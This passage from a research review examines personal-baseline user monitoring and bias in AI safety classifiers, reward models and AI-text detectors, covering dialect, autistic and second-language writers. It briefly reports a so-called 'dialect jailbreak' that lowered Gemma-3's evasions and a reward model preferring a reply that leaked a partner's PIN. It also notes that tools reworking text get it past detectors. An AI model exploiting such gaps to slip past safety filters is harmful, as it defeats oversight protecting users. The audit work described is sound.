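The blended model scored best on R², but the phone data contributed almost nothing to it. A model given only each student's identity, with no behavioural data, did about as well, with R² values from 0.17 to 0.50 across the five feelings the students rated. The personal models had the smallest errors because they started from each student's usual mood. Their negative R² values mean they could not predict how a student's mood would depart from that level.

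The general model failed on students who were not in its training data, with R² values between −0.11 and 0.01. Its better results on students who were in the data may have come partly from learning their individual phone habits. A company that tests a general model on its existing users could likewise overestimate how well the model will work for new ones.

### Who takes part

These samples are small and leave out many of the users a service would most want to understand. Guntuku and colleagues required more than 20 posts in each 30-day period, and Tsakalidis and colleagues required at least 10 in about two weeks. Someone who stops writing as their condition worsens would drop out of the data, even though the silence could be a warning. Phanord and colleagues note that depressed people may be less willing to keep answering surveys. Their study also excluded people with a history of psychosis,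 as did the one by Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues.

The volunteers had little reason to hide how they felt, but a questionnaire records only what people notice and are willing to report, and Tsakalidis and colleagues had only their annotators' impressions of mood. The writing was also unusually personal, because the teenagers were answering direct questions about their worst moments and TalkLife users had come to discuss their problems. Someone who asks an AI assistant to fix a spreadsheet reveals much less, so a change in mood may not show in their requests.

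None of these studies followed anyone who went on to hurt another person. Violence is much rarer than low mood, so samples of 24 to 500 people are unlikely to include even one case. Unlike a volunteer in a depression study, a person planning an attack also has a reason to keep their language unchanged.

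## Audits of how classifiers score different dialects

The calculations so far assume that a given concern score means the same thing for every user. But a classifier can score two people differently because they write in different dialects, even if they ask for the same thing. A population norm would then treat one of them as more worrying. A personal baseline might correct for this, depending on what kind of mistake the classifier makes. Audits of classifiers provide some evidence about the kinds of mistakes they make.

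### How an audit works

In the most controlled kind of audit, researchers write each message in two dialects with the same meaning, run both versions through one classifier, and compare how often it flags harmless messages and misses harmful ones in each dialect. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) call flagging harmless messages over-moderation and missing harmful ones under-moderation. A classifier can make both errors with the same group's messages.

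Researchers can use the same method to test how a language model rates the writer. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) describes matched guise probing, in which researchers give a language model paired tweets in two dialects and prompt it to suggest adjectives, jobs and criminal sentences for their writers.

Other audits compare texts written by people from two groups. The language is authentic, but the groups may also write about different things, so a gap in the scores may not come from dialect. Pairing each text with a translation into the other dialect avoids this problem, but a clumsy translation can itself create a gap.

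*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) starts from 17,479 real tweets in African American English, uses a language model to translate each into standard English, and translates the result back to check that the meaning survived. Three native speakers also checked 2,000 of the tweets, and for 91% of these, all three agreed on whether the meaning matched.

### African American English and the audits of 2019

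More than 30 million people speak African American English, which has consistent rules of grammar and pronunciation like any other dialect. For example, "be" can mark a habit, so "he be working" means he regularly works. Two negatives can reinforce each other, as in "ain't nobody", and speakers can leave out "is". These features are ordinary grammar, so a classifier that treats them as signs of hostility is wrong.

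*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) summarises two 2019 audits that drew attention to dialect bias in hate-speech classifiers. Sap and colleagues found that features of African American English correlated with toxicity labels in widely used collections of tweets. Classifiers trained on these collections were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English or its author identified as African American. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained a classifier on each of five collections, and all five classifiers labelled tweets in African American English as abusive substantially more often than tweets in standard English.

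Some of the bias came from the people who labelled the training data. When Sap and colleagues told annotators the likely dialect of a tweet, the annotators were significantly less likely to label it offensive. In a later study, Sap and others found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Collecting more labels in the same way would therefore reproduce the bias.

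Both audits from 2019 compared tweets by different people, so differences in subject matter may explain part of the gap. The classifiers are also out of date, but the problem persists in newer models. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* had six recent language models label paired versions of tweets as positive, negative or neutral. The two versions got different labels in 15% to 53% of pairs, depending on the model. For one of the models, Gemma-3, imperfect translation explains only a little of this disagreement. Its rate fell from 15% to 13% when the comparison was limited to tweets that kept their label when translated back and still sounded natural to native speakers. However, a different label is not necessarily a more negative one, and sentiment is only loosely related to danger.

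### Filters for image generators

Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, audited filters that screen prompts to image generators. They took 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless prompts in standard American English and had a language model rewrite each one in five other dialects. The table shows the results for three filters: NSFW-T and LatentGuard, which are research models, and OpenAI's moderation service.

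| Dialect | NSFW-T: harmless flagged | NSFW-T: harmful caught | LatentGuard: harmless flagged | LatentGuard: harmful caught | OpenAI: harmful caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 15.6% | 71.6% | 3.8% | 37.3% | 30.0% |
| African American English | 32.4% | 88.1% | 8.1% | 52.4% | 26.9% |
| Chicano English | 43.8% | 76.1% | 2.8% | 45.2% | 28.2% |
| Singaporean English | 21.3% | 74.1% | 8.6% | 41.9% | 28.5% |
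| Indian English | 15.7% | 69.4% | 1.3% | 34.6% | 29.8% |
| Jamaican English | 8.0% | 73.2% | 6.5% | 41.7% | 25.4% |

The NSFW-T filter flagged harmless prompts twice as often in African American English as in standard English, and almost three times as often in Chicano English. The score for one harmless prompt, which described an unmade bed with a laptop on it, rose from 0.07 to 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1 when a language model rewrote it in African American English. But the filter flagged Jamaican English half as often as standard English, so it does not penalise every departure from standard English.

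OpenAI's service had the opposite problem. It flagged at most 0.3% of harmless prompts in any dialect, but it missed more of the harmful ones in African American and Jamaican English. It also caught a smaller share of harmful prompts in Bavarian than in standard German (24% compared with 32%), and a slightly smaller share in Egyptian than in standard Arabic.

LatentGuard's mistake was flagging harmless prompts in African American English about twice as often as harmless prompts in standard English. Kim and colleagues describe it as over-flagging harmful prompts in dialect, but catching more of those prompts is an improvement because they really are harmful.

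A filter might react to any unfamiliar text, not just dialect. To test this, Kim and colleagues added random typos to the standard prompts until they differed from the originals as much as the dialect versions did, according to a model that measures similarity of meaning. The typos hardly changed how often NSFW-T flagged harmless prompts, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain its bias. Unfamiliarity explains more of the results for OpenAI's service. Typos matched to Jamaican English reduced the share of harmful prompts it caught by 2.8 points, compared with 4.6 points for the dialect itself.

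The audit's main weakness is that no native speakers wrote or checked the prompts. The rewriting sometimes changed more than grammar. In one harmless prompt about a boy on a skateboard, a "dynamic jump trick" became a "sick jump trick", and the score rose from 0.05 to 0.92. Some of that increase may come from the word "sick", which speakers of many dialects use as praise.

Kim and colleagues also trained their own versions of NSFW-T. A version trained only on standard English was 95% accurate overall but 68% accurate for the group it served worst. Its false positive rate in the other dialects differed from that in standard English by 11 points on average. When as little as 1% of the training prompts were in the other dialects, the gap almost disappeared. The test may have been too easy, though, because the harmful prompts came from a collection of risky requests and the harmless ones from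 photo captions. The classifier could have succeeded partly by recognising where each prompt came from.

### Filters for chatbots

In *Lost in Localization*, Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 safety filters on 1,341 Singlish messages and their translations into three other languages. Singlish is a form of English that draws on Malay, Hokkien and Tamil. Its speakers say "jump down MRT track" to express frustration (the MRT is Singapore's metro), but most of the filters treated the phrase as a serious sign of self-harm. On a service with such a filter, someone who complains this way every week could have a permanently high concern score.

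Chua and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine the share of flags that were correct with the share of harmful messages found. On Singlish, Google's Perspective API scored 0.38, Meta's LlamaGuard 4 scored 0.61, WildGuard scored 0.79 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard scored 0.82. The researchers emphasise that WildGuard fell from 0.86 on standard English tests to 0.47 on theirs, but the 0.47 is an average over four languages, including Tamil, on which it scored only 0.02.

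These scores are a poor measure of how the filters treat harmless Singlish. Because 77% of the messages were harmful, a filter that flagged everything would have had an F1 score of 0.87, higher than gpt-oss-safeguard's. The researchers also included messages designed to make filters fail, and had no standard English versions for comparison. The result for the metro phrase is therefore clearer evidence of dialect bias than the F1 scores.

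In an earlier study, *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2024) had three small language models rate the toxicity of statements in 60 language varieties. The models' accuracy in a dialect differed from their accuracy in the corresponding standard language by only about 4 points on average. This small gap does not rule out bias, because the models agreed with human ratings only about half the time, and a model can be equally inaccurate in two dialects while making different mistakes in each.

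An audit needs to count both false positives and missed hate speech, as a test by Sabadin and colleagues shows, although it compared languages rather than dialects. Sabadin and colleagues gave five openly available systems hateful statements without slurs or swearing, along with harmless statements that resembled hate speech. The larger of two versions of Qwen3Guard flagged 26% of the harmless statements in English and 20% of those in Hindi written in Latin letters, but it missed 9% of the hateful statements in English and 77% of those in Hindi. Counting only false positives would make the system appear to treat Hindi speakers better.

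Sabadin and colleagues argue that filters should judge messages by what they do rather than by the words they contain. All three authors disclose ties to a company that develops such filters. Their test shows that existing filters do badly, but it did not include any of the company's products, so it does not show that the company's approach would do better.

### Reward models

Dialect can also affect how companies train AI assistants. A reward model gives each response a score meant to reflect what people would prefer, and training steers the assistant towards responses that score well. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. They used rules to translate all the text into African American English and checked whether the models still scored the better response higher.

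All 17 models were less accurate in African American English, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One example was a request for a partner's iPhone PIN. In standard English, the reward model correctly scored a refusal higher, but in African American English it gave the higher score to a response that revealed the PIN.

In this test, the better and worse responses were both in African American English. If a reward model had taken the same number of points off every response in the dialect, the deductions would have cancelled out and its accuracy would not have changed. The models must therefore have become worse at telling good responses from bad ones, unless the translation damaged the text.

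The machine translations into African American English may have scored lower partly because they sounded unnatural. In an earlier evaluation of some of the translation rules, speakers of the dialect rated the results 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural. Mire and colleagues also compared how 17 reward models scored the same text in both dialects. All 17 scored standard English higher than the machine translations. When people had written both versions, six models scored standard English higher, nine scored African American English higher and two showed no clear difference. Most of the human-written texts were tweets without a prompt, so the two tests differed in more than naturalness. Still, the evidence that reward models score African American English lower in general is much weaker for text that people wrote.

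### Dialect and stated identity

A model can infer a user's background from their dialect, or the user can state it. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, compared these cases by asking two language models to complete 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. Some prompts included a short biography describing the user as a Black, Singaporean or White man who worked in sales. Other prompts had no biography, and the instruction was in African American English, Singlish or standard English. The sentence openings were always in standard English.

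Qwen-3 never refused, so the results on refusals come only from the other model, Google's Gemma-3. Haq and Saldías counted any failure to complete the sentence as a refusal. Of the 1,743 failures, only 38 were outright refusals and 1,705 were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt. The biography of a Black man led to 630 evasions in about 2,200 responses. The instruction in African American English led to 116 evasions, and the one in Singlish led to 16.

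Haq and Saldías call this a "dialect jailbreak" because refusals fell sharply when dialect replaced the biography. But the plain instruction in standard English, with no biography, led to only 95 evasions. Singlish reduced evasions below that number, but African American English did not. They also used just one instruction per dialect, so the results may reflect the wording. The one in African American English contains the garbled phrase "hit with a me". Since the task was to complete encyclopaedia sentences, a lower refusal rate does not mean that the model missed anything dangerous.

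The stronger result is that stating a user's race changed Gemma-3's behaviour. Assistants can store such details and use them in later conversations. A personal baseline for the user's own messages would not correct how the model reacts to stored details.

### Which biases a personal baseline removes

All these audits test how models judge the content of individual texts. None tracks a user over time or calculates a deviation score, so applying their results to systems that look for unusual behaviour is an inference. The running example shows what would happen if a concern score had the same faults.

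Suppose the classifier adds 15 points to every message in a certain dialect, and too few users write in it to change the population norm. The threshold of 46 used earlier for new users flags about 2% of all weekly scores. Users who write in the dialect now average 35 instead of 20, so the threshold flags 20% of their weeks. About 18% of these users have long-run averages above 46 and are flagged in more than half of their weeks, compared with 1.5% of other users.

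A personal baseline removes this gap because the extra 15 points are in both the user's current score and their usual one:

(x + 15) − (m + 15) = x − m

The gap remains during the cold start. In the first week, the service flags 20% of users who write in the dialect and 2% of the others. With shrinkage, the rates are 5% and 2% in the second week, and 3% and 2% after four weeks of history.

An offset of 15 points is larger than the bias Kim and colleagues measured. The increase in NSFW-T's false positives from 16% to 32% for African American English corresponds to a shift of about 0.55 standard deviations if scores are normally distributed. In the example, that shift would be 7 points, and the population threshold would flag about 7% of weeks. The effect on weekly scores could be greater, however, because averaging many messages reduces random variation but not a constant offset.

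Subtracting a personal baseline leaves other biases in place. The next table assumes that the service has a settled personal baseline, a within-person standard deviation of 5 for everyone and the 1% threshold used earlier. The last column shows how often the service detects a change that would raise the score by 15 points in standard English.

| How the classifier treats the dialect | Harmless weeks flagged | Weeks flagged after a harmful change |
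|---|---|---|
| The same as standard English | 1% | 75% |
| Adds 15 points to every message | 1% | 75% |
| Responds half as strongly to real harm | 1% | 20% |
| Halves every difference between weeks | almost none | 5% |
| Adds 15 points, but the user writes in the dialect only every other week | 10% | 59% |

In the third row, the harmful change raises the score by only 7.5 points, so detection falls from 75% to about 20%. Subtracting the user's average doesn't make that rise any larger. An audit of false positives would miss the problem, because harmless users in this row are flagged as rarely as anyone else.

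In the fourth row, the classifier also halves the ordinary variation between weeks. Here, once the service had enough history for each user, it could bring detection back to 75% by using that user's own standard deviation.

The audits include both an offset and a weaker response. For African American English, NSFW-T's average score rose by 0.14 on harmless prompts and 0.13 on harmful ones, which is close to a pure offset. For Chicano English, it rose by 0.23 on harmless prompts but only 0.05 on harmful ones, so a switch from harmless to harmful requests would stand out less, even against a personal baseline. This may be partly because scores can't go above 1, which leaves little room for harmful prompts to score higher.

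OpenAI's service seems to respond more weakly to harmful prompts in dialect, without the offset, since it caught fewer of them while flagging almost no harmless ones. But even for Jamaican English, the share it caught only fell from 30% to 25%, so a response half as strong is a pessimistic assumption for English dialects. The assumption is less pessimistic for some languages. In tests by Sabadin and colleagues, the larger Qwen3Guard scored a random hateful statement above a random harmless one 84% of the time in English but only 54% of the time in Hindi written in Latin letters, barely better than guessing.

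The last row of the table describes people who switch between dialects. Mire and colleagues cite research on African Americans who feel they must switch to standard English to get good results from speech recognition or chatbots. If such a user writes in African American English every other week, the personal baseline settles halfway between the two levels, and the service flags about 20% of the weeks in African American English and almost none of the others. As with erratic users, using the user's own standard deviation nearly eliminates these false positives but lowers detection, here to 31%.

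The worst case is a user who has always written to the assistant in standard English and then switches to another dialect. Their score rises by 15 points, and the personal baseline flags the first week 75% of the time, the same rate as if they had started planning to hurt someone. If the user had averaged 20 until then, the population threshold of 46 would flag that week only about 1% of the time.

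A service could avoid this by detecting the dialect of each message and subtracting the average for that dialect. This would also help in the first week, before the service has any history. But it would mean classifying users by a trait closely tied to race, and Mire and colleagues warn that models that understand African American English better could increase surveillance of people who speak it. Correcting the classifier would avoid the need to label users by dialect. It would also help with rules that act on a message's content alone, where a personal baseline has no effect.

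## How autistic people and second-language writers are judged

Like dialect, autism and writing in a second language are harmless reasons why a person's language may differ from the majority's. Researchers have studied how programs and strangers judge people in both groups, mostly on whether a computer wrote a text or whether a speaker is lying. Researchers often know the right answer in these studies, so they can count false positives, though neither judgement is the same as deciding whether a user is dangerous.

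Detectors of machine-written text are classifiers that learn what human and machine writing usually look like, then apply the same standard to everyone, as a population norm does. But many of them flag text for being too predictable rather than for being unusual.

### Posts from autism forums

Several autistic students and academics have said that others wrongly accused them of using AI. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) tests whether a detector makes this mistake more often with autistic writers. The study used 59,947 Reddit posts, one per author, from 13 forums about autism and 12 general forums where people tell similar personal stories. The detector flagged 1.9% of the posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others.

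Posts from the autism forums tended to be shorter, and the detector flagged short posts more often. Chambers and Kelley therefore repeated the test on 33,216 posts, each cut to 300 words. The detector flagged 1.7% of the posts from autism forums and 1.2% of the others.

Chambers and Kelley summarise the gap with odds ratios. The odds of a flag are the number of flagged posts divided by the number of unflagged ones, so 1.7% is 17 to 983 and 1.2% is 12 to 988. Dividing the first by the second gives a ratio of 1.42. After adjusting for features such as sentence length and the date of the post, they got 1.50, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.24 to 1.81. The adjusted ratio for the full-length posts was 1.25. Their model used the detector's probability scores instead of its yes-or-no decisions, so the adjusted and unadjusted ratios don't measure quite the same thing. Because flags are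 rare, an odds ratio of 1.50 means that a flag is about 50% more likely, though still unlikely.

Nobody checked who was autistic, and people without autism also post in autism forums, often about relatives, while autistic people post in other forums too. Chambers and Kelley removed posts that mentioned an autistic relative and dropped anyone from the general group who had also posted in an autism forum. The remaining errors probably make the gap look smaller than it is. For example, if 20% of the autism group were not autistic and 3% of the general group were autistic, the true gap would be about 0.65 percentage points instead of 0.5.

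The two groups also wrote about different things, which could widen or narrow the gap. Some of the posts written since 2020 may have been machine-generated. OpenAI released the detector in 2019 to recognise the output of GPT-2, a language model that came out more than three years before ChatGPT. The result is decent evidence of a small bias in that detector, but weak evidence about current ones.

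It is also unclear what the detector was reacting to. The posts from autism forums were no more predictable than the others, and their sentences varied in length just as much.

Dialect audits often use machine rewriting to keep the topic constant, but this method may not work for autistic writing. In *Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication*, Rizvi, Rizvi and colleagues (2026) asked language models to rewrite sentences the way an autistic person would and the way a non-autistic person would. Most models produced nearly the same text for both, and one often left the autistic version blank.

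### Second-language essays

The best-known evidence of bias in these detectors comes from *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023), which tested seven detectors on 91 essays that Chinese students had written for the TOEFL, an English test, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 18 were flagged by all seven detectors and 89 by at least one.

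Liang and colleagues attributed the gap to perplexity, a measure of how difficult each next word is for a language model to predict. A limited vocabulary makes a text easier to predict, and machine-written text is usually predictable too. When they had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the share flagged fell from 61% to 12%. When they had ChatGPT simplify the American essays, the share flagged rose from 5% to 57%. The second result is hard to interpret because ChatGPT had in fact rewritten those essays. The first is more convincing, since the detectors flagged fewer essays after ChatGPT had edited them.

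The samples were small, and the two groups differed in age and subject as well as language. Newer tests have had more mixed results. Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, ran a commercial detector, Plagramme, on the same English essays and on Czech essays by learners and native speakers. Pangram, which sells a detector, has published its own comparison with Turnitin, a rival widely used in universities.

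| Texts | Detector | Second-language texts flagged | First-language texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOEFL and American school essays, 2023 test | Average of seven | 61% | 5% |
| The same essays, newer test | Plagramme | 23% | 0% |
| Czech essays by learners and schoolchildren | Plagramme | 2% | 1% |
| Czech essays by advanced learners and older pupils | Plagramme | 0% | 3.5% |
| English texts of at least 300 words | Turnitin | 1.4% | 1.3% |
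| English texts of at least 300 words | Pangram | 0.02% | 0.00% |

Essays by learners of Czech were harder to predict than those by native speakers, so the original explanation may not hold for every language. Al Ali and colleagues suggest that learners' limited vocabulary makes a text more predictable while their grammatical mistakes make it less so, and that mistakes matter more in Czech because its word endings are complicated. In the newer test of the English essays, predictability had almost no relation to Plagramme's scores, so something else must explain why the tool still flagged 23% of the TOEFL essays.

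Al Ali and colleagues also trained their own detectors, and one shows how misleading such a comparison can be. At first it wrongly flagged 48% of the learners' essays and only 28% of the schoolchildren's. But the schoolchildren's files contained an unusual kind of space character, which the detector apparently associated with human writing. With ordinary spaces, it flagged 58% of the schoolchildren's essays. An improved version flagged 33% of the learners' essays and 38% of the schoolchildren's, so it showed no bias against learners but was far too inaccurate to use.

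The largest recent test on real applicants found no evidence that detectors wrongly flagged international applicants, or those who had taken an English test, at a higher rate. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) studied 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy and counted every flag on an essay from before ChatGPT's release as a mistake. Under the strictest settings, GPTZero, another commercial detector, wrongly flagged 0.8% of those earlier applicants on at least one essay, and Pangram's detector flagged 0.3%.

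A rate of 0.8% amounts to only about 30 wrongly flagged applicants, too few to rule out a moderate difference between groups. Applicants to a competitive master's programme also probably write better English than most second-language writers. Still, a gap as large as the one from 2023 would have been obvious.

Both detectors can also label a text "mixed", meaning written partly by a human and partly by a machine. When Isley and colleagues counted those labels as flags, Pangram's false positive rate rose to between 6% and 12% of applicants, depending on the year.

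HEPI, a British higher education think tank, concludes in *AI detectors and the fairness gap* that false positive rates vary widely between tools and are highest for students who learned English later. All this evidence fits the claim that rates vary widely. The claim about students who learned English later fits the results for older detectors and Plagramme's results in English, but not the results from Isley and colleagues.

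### Edited and translated writing

Second-language writers often pay an editor to correct their English, which lets researchers compare the original and edited versions of the same text. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 freely available detectors of machine-written text on 135,389 documents from Wordvice, an editing company that employs one of them. They measured false positives on documents from 2018 to 2022, when machine-written text was still rare.

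One detector flagged every document and another flagged almost none. These extremes arose partly because the test used the same cutoff for all 13 detectors. The effect of editing is more informative. After a human editor corrected the documents, Fast-DetectGPT flagged 32% of them, up from 25%, while MAGE flagged 8%, down from 17%. (Another table in the paper puts the fall for MAGE at 13 percentage points.) Scores changed more for documents that were more heavily edited. On a scale from 0 to 1, MAGE's score fell by an average of 0.03 for the most lightly edited fifth of the documents and by 0.21 for the most heavily edited fifth.

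These shifts matter for personal baselines because a writer who hires an editor for the first time will produce text that differs from their earlier work, even though the author and ideas are the same. Depending on the detector, the edited text will look either more or less suspicious than that earlier work. Park and colleagues didn't include first-language writers for comparison, so their results can't show which group detectors treat worse.

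AI editing has a larger effect. Du and Koga (2025), in *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection*, describe a study of letters to a dermatology journal in which detectors classified 97–100% of the originals as human. The detectors flagged 75–85% of the letters after ChatGPT polished them for readability. Shue, Jairath and Hu (2025), in *Response to "ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and artificial intelligence detection"*, reply that this held whatever the writers' language background. Du and Koga object that the study treated writers at American institutions as native speakers, although many are not.

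Even if a detector reacts to AI polishing equally for everyone, it will flag second-language writers more often if they use AI polishing tools more. They seem to do so. In 2025, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69% of the international applicants that Isley and colleagues studied, compared with 39% of the domestic ones. Whether these flags are mistakes depends on the rules about AI use. The master's programme they applied to had banned AI writing, but many journals and employers allow authors to use AI to correct their English.

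*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram's detector flagged 64–80% of published abstracts after light AI editing, and GPTZero flagged 38–49%. But after a tool designed to disguise machine writing reworked AI-labelled texts, more than 96% of them got past both detectors. A writer who openly uses AI to translate a paragraph may therefore be more likely to be flagged than one who is trying to cheat.

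### Comparing a student with their earlier essays

A college could instead compare each essay with the same student's earlier work, much as Lane and Brodley compared new commands with an account's history. As with dialect, this would remove a constant bias. None of the detector studies above tried this, so their error rates apply only to the common standard.

The figures from Isley and colleagues suggest how much a personal baseline could help. Each applicant submitted five essays. On its loosest settings, GPTZero wrongly flagged 1.4% of the essays from 2020 and 6.4% of the applicants. It would have flagged only 1.4% of applicants if all its mistakes had fallen on the same few writers, and 6.8% if they had fallen on essays at random. The actual figure is close to random, so knowing that one essay had been wrongly flagged was little help in predicting whether the detector would misjudge the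 same person's next one. With this detector and these applicants, there was little lasting personal bias for a baseline to remove.

A personal baseline should help more with a detector that reacts strongly to a limited vocabulary, since a writer's vocabulary changes slowly. But it would have trouble distinguishing students who improve from students who cheat, because a year of learning English may change someone's writing as much as cheating does.

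The college would also need earlier essays that the student definitely wrote alone. By 2025, 56% of the applicants in the admissions study had submitted at least one essay that GPTZero classified as mainly machine-written. If a student had used ChatGPT since their first assignment, their record would be consistent, and the college might become suspicious only when the student wrote an essay without it. Supervised writing would avoid this problem, but people write differently in an exam hall than at home.

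### Human judges

Human reviewers have their own norms. In the admissions study, five admissions officers each read up to 100 essays, half of which GPTZero had classified as AI-written. Of the essays the officers thought were more likely to be by AI, GPTZero had classified 68% as AI-written. The other 32% were probably by people. The officers also gave lower marks to essays they suspected, and the difference remained after Isley and colleagues adjusted for writing quality and GPTZero's classification.

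Autistic people can also face suspicion in conversation. In *Autistic Adults May Be Erroneously Perceived as Deceptive and Lacking Credibility*, Lim, Young and Brewer (2021) left people alone in a room with an envelope containing $20, after telling them not to take the money and to answer truthfully when asked about it. Everyone complied. The researchers then filmed an interviewer asking each person whether they had taken the money. The final set of videos showed 30 autistic and 29 non-autistic adults. Each of 1,410 online viewers watched one video and rated either how truthful or how credible the person seemed.

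*The Brunswik Lens Model*, a later paper on autism and deception, reports that viewers judged the autistic adults to be more deceptive than the non-autistic speakers, although everyone had told the truth. Autism may not account for the whole difference. The non-autistic speakers were all university students and about half were women, whereas 21 of the 30 autistic speakers were men.

Lim and colleagues expected viewers to misread behaviour such as avoiding eye contact and fidgeting. People in many countries believe that liars do both, but research has found no good evidence for this. *The Behavioral Presentation of Autistic Adults in a Forensic Interview* notes that police, judges and jurors rely on such cues too. There is little reason to think autistic adults lie more than other adults. In *Autistic adults' inclination to lie in everyday situations*, they reported being slightly less inclined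 to lie, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Autistic people can also be misjudged on what they say. In *Police suspect interviews with autistic adults*, Bagnall, Cadman and colleagues (2023) interviewed 32 autistic and 33 non-autistic adults who had taken part in a virtual burglary scenario as either innocent or guilty suspects. The innocent autistic suspects gave fewer details supporting their innocence than the innocent non-autistic suspects did. An interviewer who expects innocent people to volunteer such details could therefore misjudge autistic suspects, even without seeing their faces.

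To test a personal baseline, researchers must show viewers how the speaker normally behaves. Lim and colleagues showed each viewer only one short interview with a stranger. The experiment in *Autism and detecting verbal truth and lies* also gave viewers nothing to compare the speaker with, and their accuracy was close to chance. Neither study can show how much a baseline would help.

A baseline showing that someone rarely makes eye contact should at least give viewers less reason to find this suspicious in an interview. But it would not help them recognise a lie unless that person behaved differently when lying. A baseline from a relaxed chat could even cause new mistakes, since an honest person may also behave differently when accused of theft.

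Another option is to tell viewers about the diagnosis, which works rather like comparing the person with a peer group. Lim and colleagues cite an experiment in which mock jurors thought a defendant was more honest and less guilty if they knew he was autistic. But this requires people to disclose a diagnosis to strangers who are judging them.

### Words for oneself

A classifier can also misread the words people use for themselves. *Beyond Keywords* (Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues, 2025) tested how four small language models judged whether 2,121 sentences were ableist, here meaning prejudiced against autistic people. The models often labelled "aspie" and "autie", informal terms that some autistic people use for themselves, as ableist even when the writer was plainly describing themselves. But they accepted sentences that called autism a deficit or an illness, although their instructions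 included 58 examples of such sentences that human annotators had labelled ableist.

Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2025), in *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, compared AI ratings of 200 comments with those of disabled people and found that the AI ratings were sometimes too low and sometimes too high. On a ten-point scale, three toxicity classifiers gave the 175 ableist comments an average rating of 2.5, while disabled participants gave them 7.1. But GPT-4, Claude and Llama tended to rate comments as more ableist than disabled participants did, especially the 25 harmless ones. These included remarks about personal experience, such as being unable to wear a mask because of a heart condition.

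If a concern score made the same mistake with "aspie", a personal baseline would correct it for people who had always used the word, but not for someone who started using it after a recent diagnosis. It also wouldn't correct a classifier that scores abuse of disabled people too low.

### Good days and bad days

The groups discussed so far differ from the majority in fairly stable ways. Other people's communication varies with fatigue, stress or illness. Someone with a chronic condition may write long, friendly messages most weeks and short, blunt ones when their symptoms get worse.

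In the running example, suppose a harmless user averages 20 in ordinary weeks and 35 during flare-ups of an illness, which take up one week in five. Their overall average is 23, so with the usual within-person standard deviation of 5, their personal threshold is 34.6. The service flags 53% of their weeks of illness, or about five or six a year, and almost none of the others. If it used the population threshold of 50.2, it would flag about 0.1% of the weeks of illness.

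If the service uses this user's own standard deviation, which is 7.8, it flags only 11% of their weeks of illness. But if the user became dangerous and their scores rose by another 15 points, the service would detect it in 28% of weeks instead of 62%. A separate baseline for bad weeks would work better, but the service would have to know when the user was ill. It could ask, or try to infer it from the messages, but many people would not want a chat service to keep a record of their answers or its inferences.

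A personal baseline can also miss a harmful change that happens while someone is exhausted. If exhaustion makes them write less and their score falls, the harmful change may only raise the score back to its usual level.

The 15 points are invented. No study in this section can supply a real figure, because none compares the same person on good and bad days. Guntuku and colleagues' study of Facebook posts before hospital visits comes closer, but it did not test how often a system that looks for dangerous users would have flagged the patients.

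## Tests of AI assistants that use a person's history

A user's history can serve as a personal baseline, against which their latest behaviour is compared to see whether it is unusual for them. An AI assistant that remembers earlier conversations can also use that history as context to interpret a new request. These two uses can lead to opposite conclusions about the same user.

Suppose a user has written for months about wanting to hurt a former colleague, and averages 50. This week they only ask what time the colleague's gym closes, and score 15. Their personal deviation is (15 − 50) / 5 = −7, so a service that looks for upward jumps treats this as an unusually calm week. But for an assistant that takes the earlier conversations into account, the question may be the most alarming thing the user has written. A personal baseline subtracts the past from the present, so a worrying past makes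 a new message look more ordinary, even though the same past makes the message look worse when used as context.

Because attackers are so rare, even strong evidence from context can leave a low probability that a user is dangerous. If 1 in a million people who ask when a gym closes is planning to attack someone there, and a record of threats multiplies the odds by 1,000, then only about 1 in 1,000 askers with such a record is planning an attack. An assistant can respond to such odds by answering more carefully, which inconveniences a harmless user much less than a ban would.

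Most recent tests of AI assistants use a person's history as context. *PersonaDrift* (2025), a benchmark for monitoring dementia through conversation, instead uses it as a baseline to detect gradual changes in how the person talks.

### Safety summaries

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a model trained for safety reasoning that writes short factual notes, called safety summaries, about earlier signs of suicide risk, self-harm or possible violence. ChatGPT uses these notes in a later conversation only if they are relevant to a serious safety concern. It may then refuse to give details, try to calm the situation or suggest something safer. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and does not intend them for general personalisation. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to create a note and how long ChatGPT should take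 it into account.

OpenAI tested the changes on difficult conversations in which the risk became clear only over time. Across separate conversations, safe responses by GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, improved by 52% in cases of harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. Within single long conversations, the improvements were 16% and 50% respectively.

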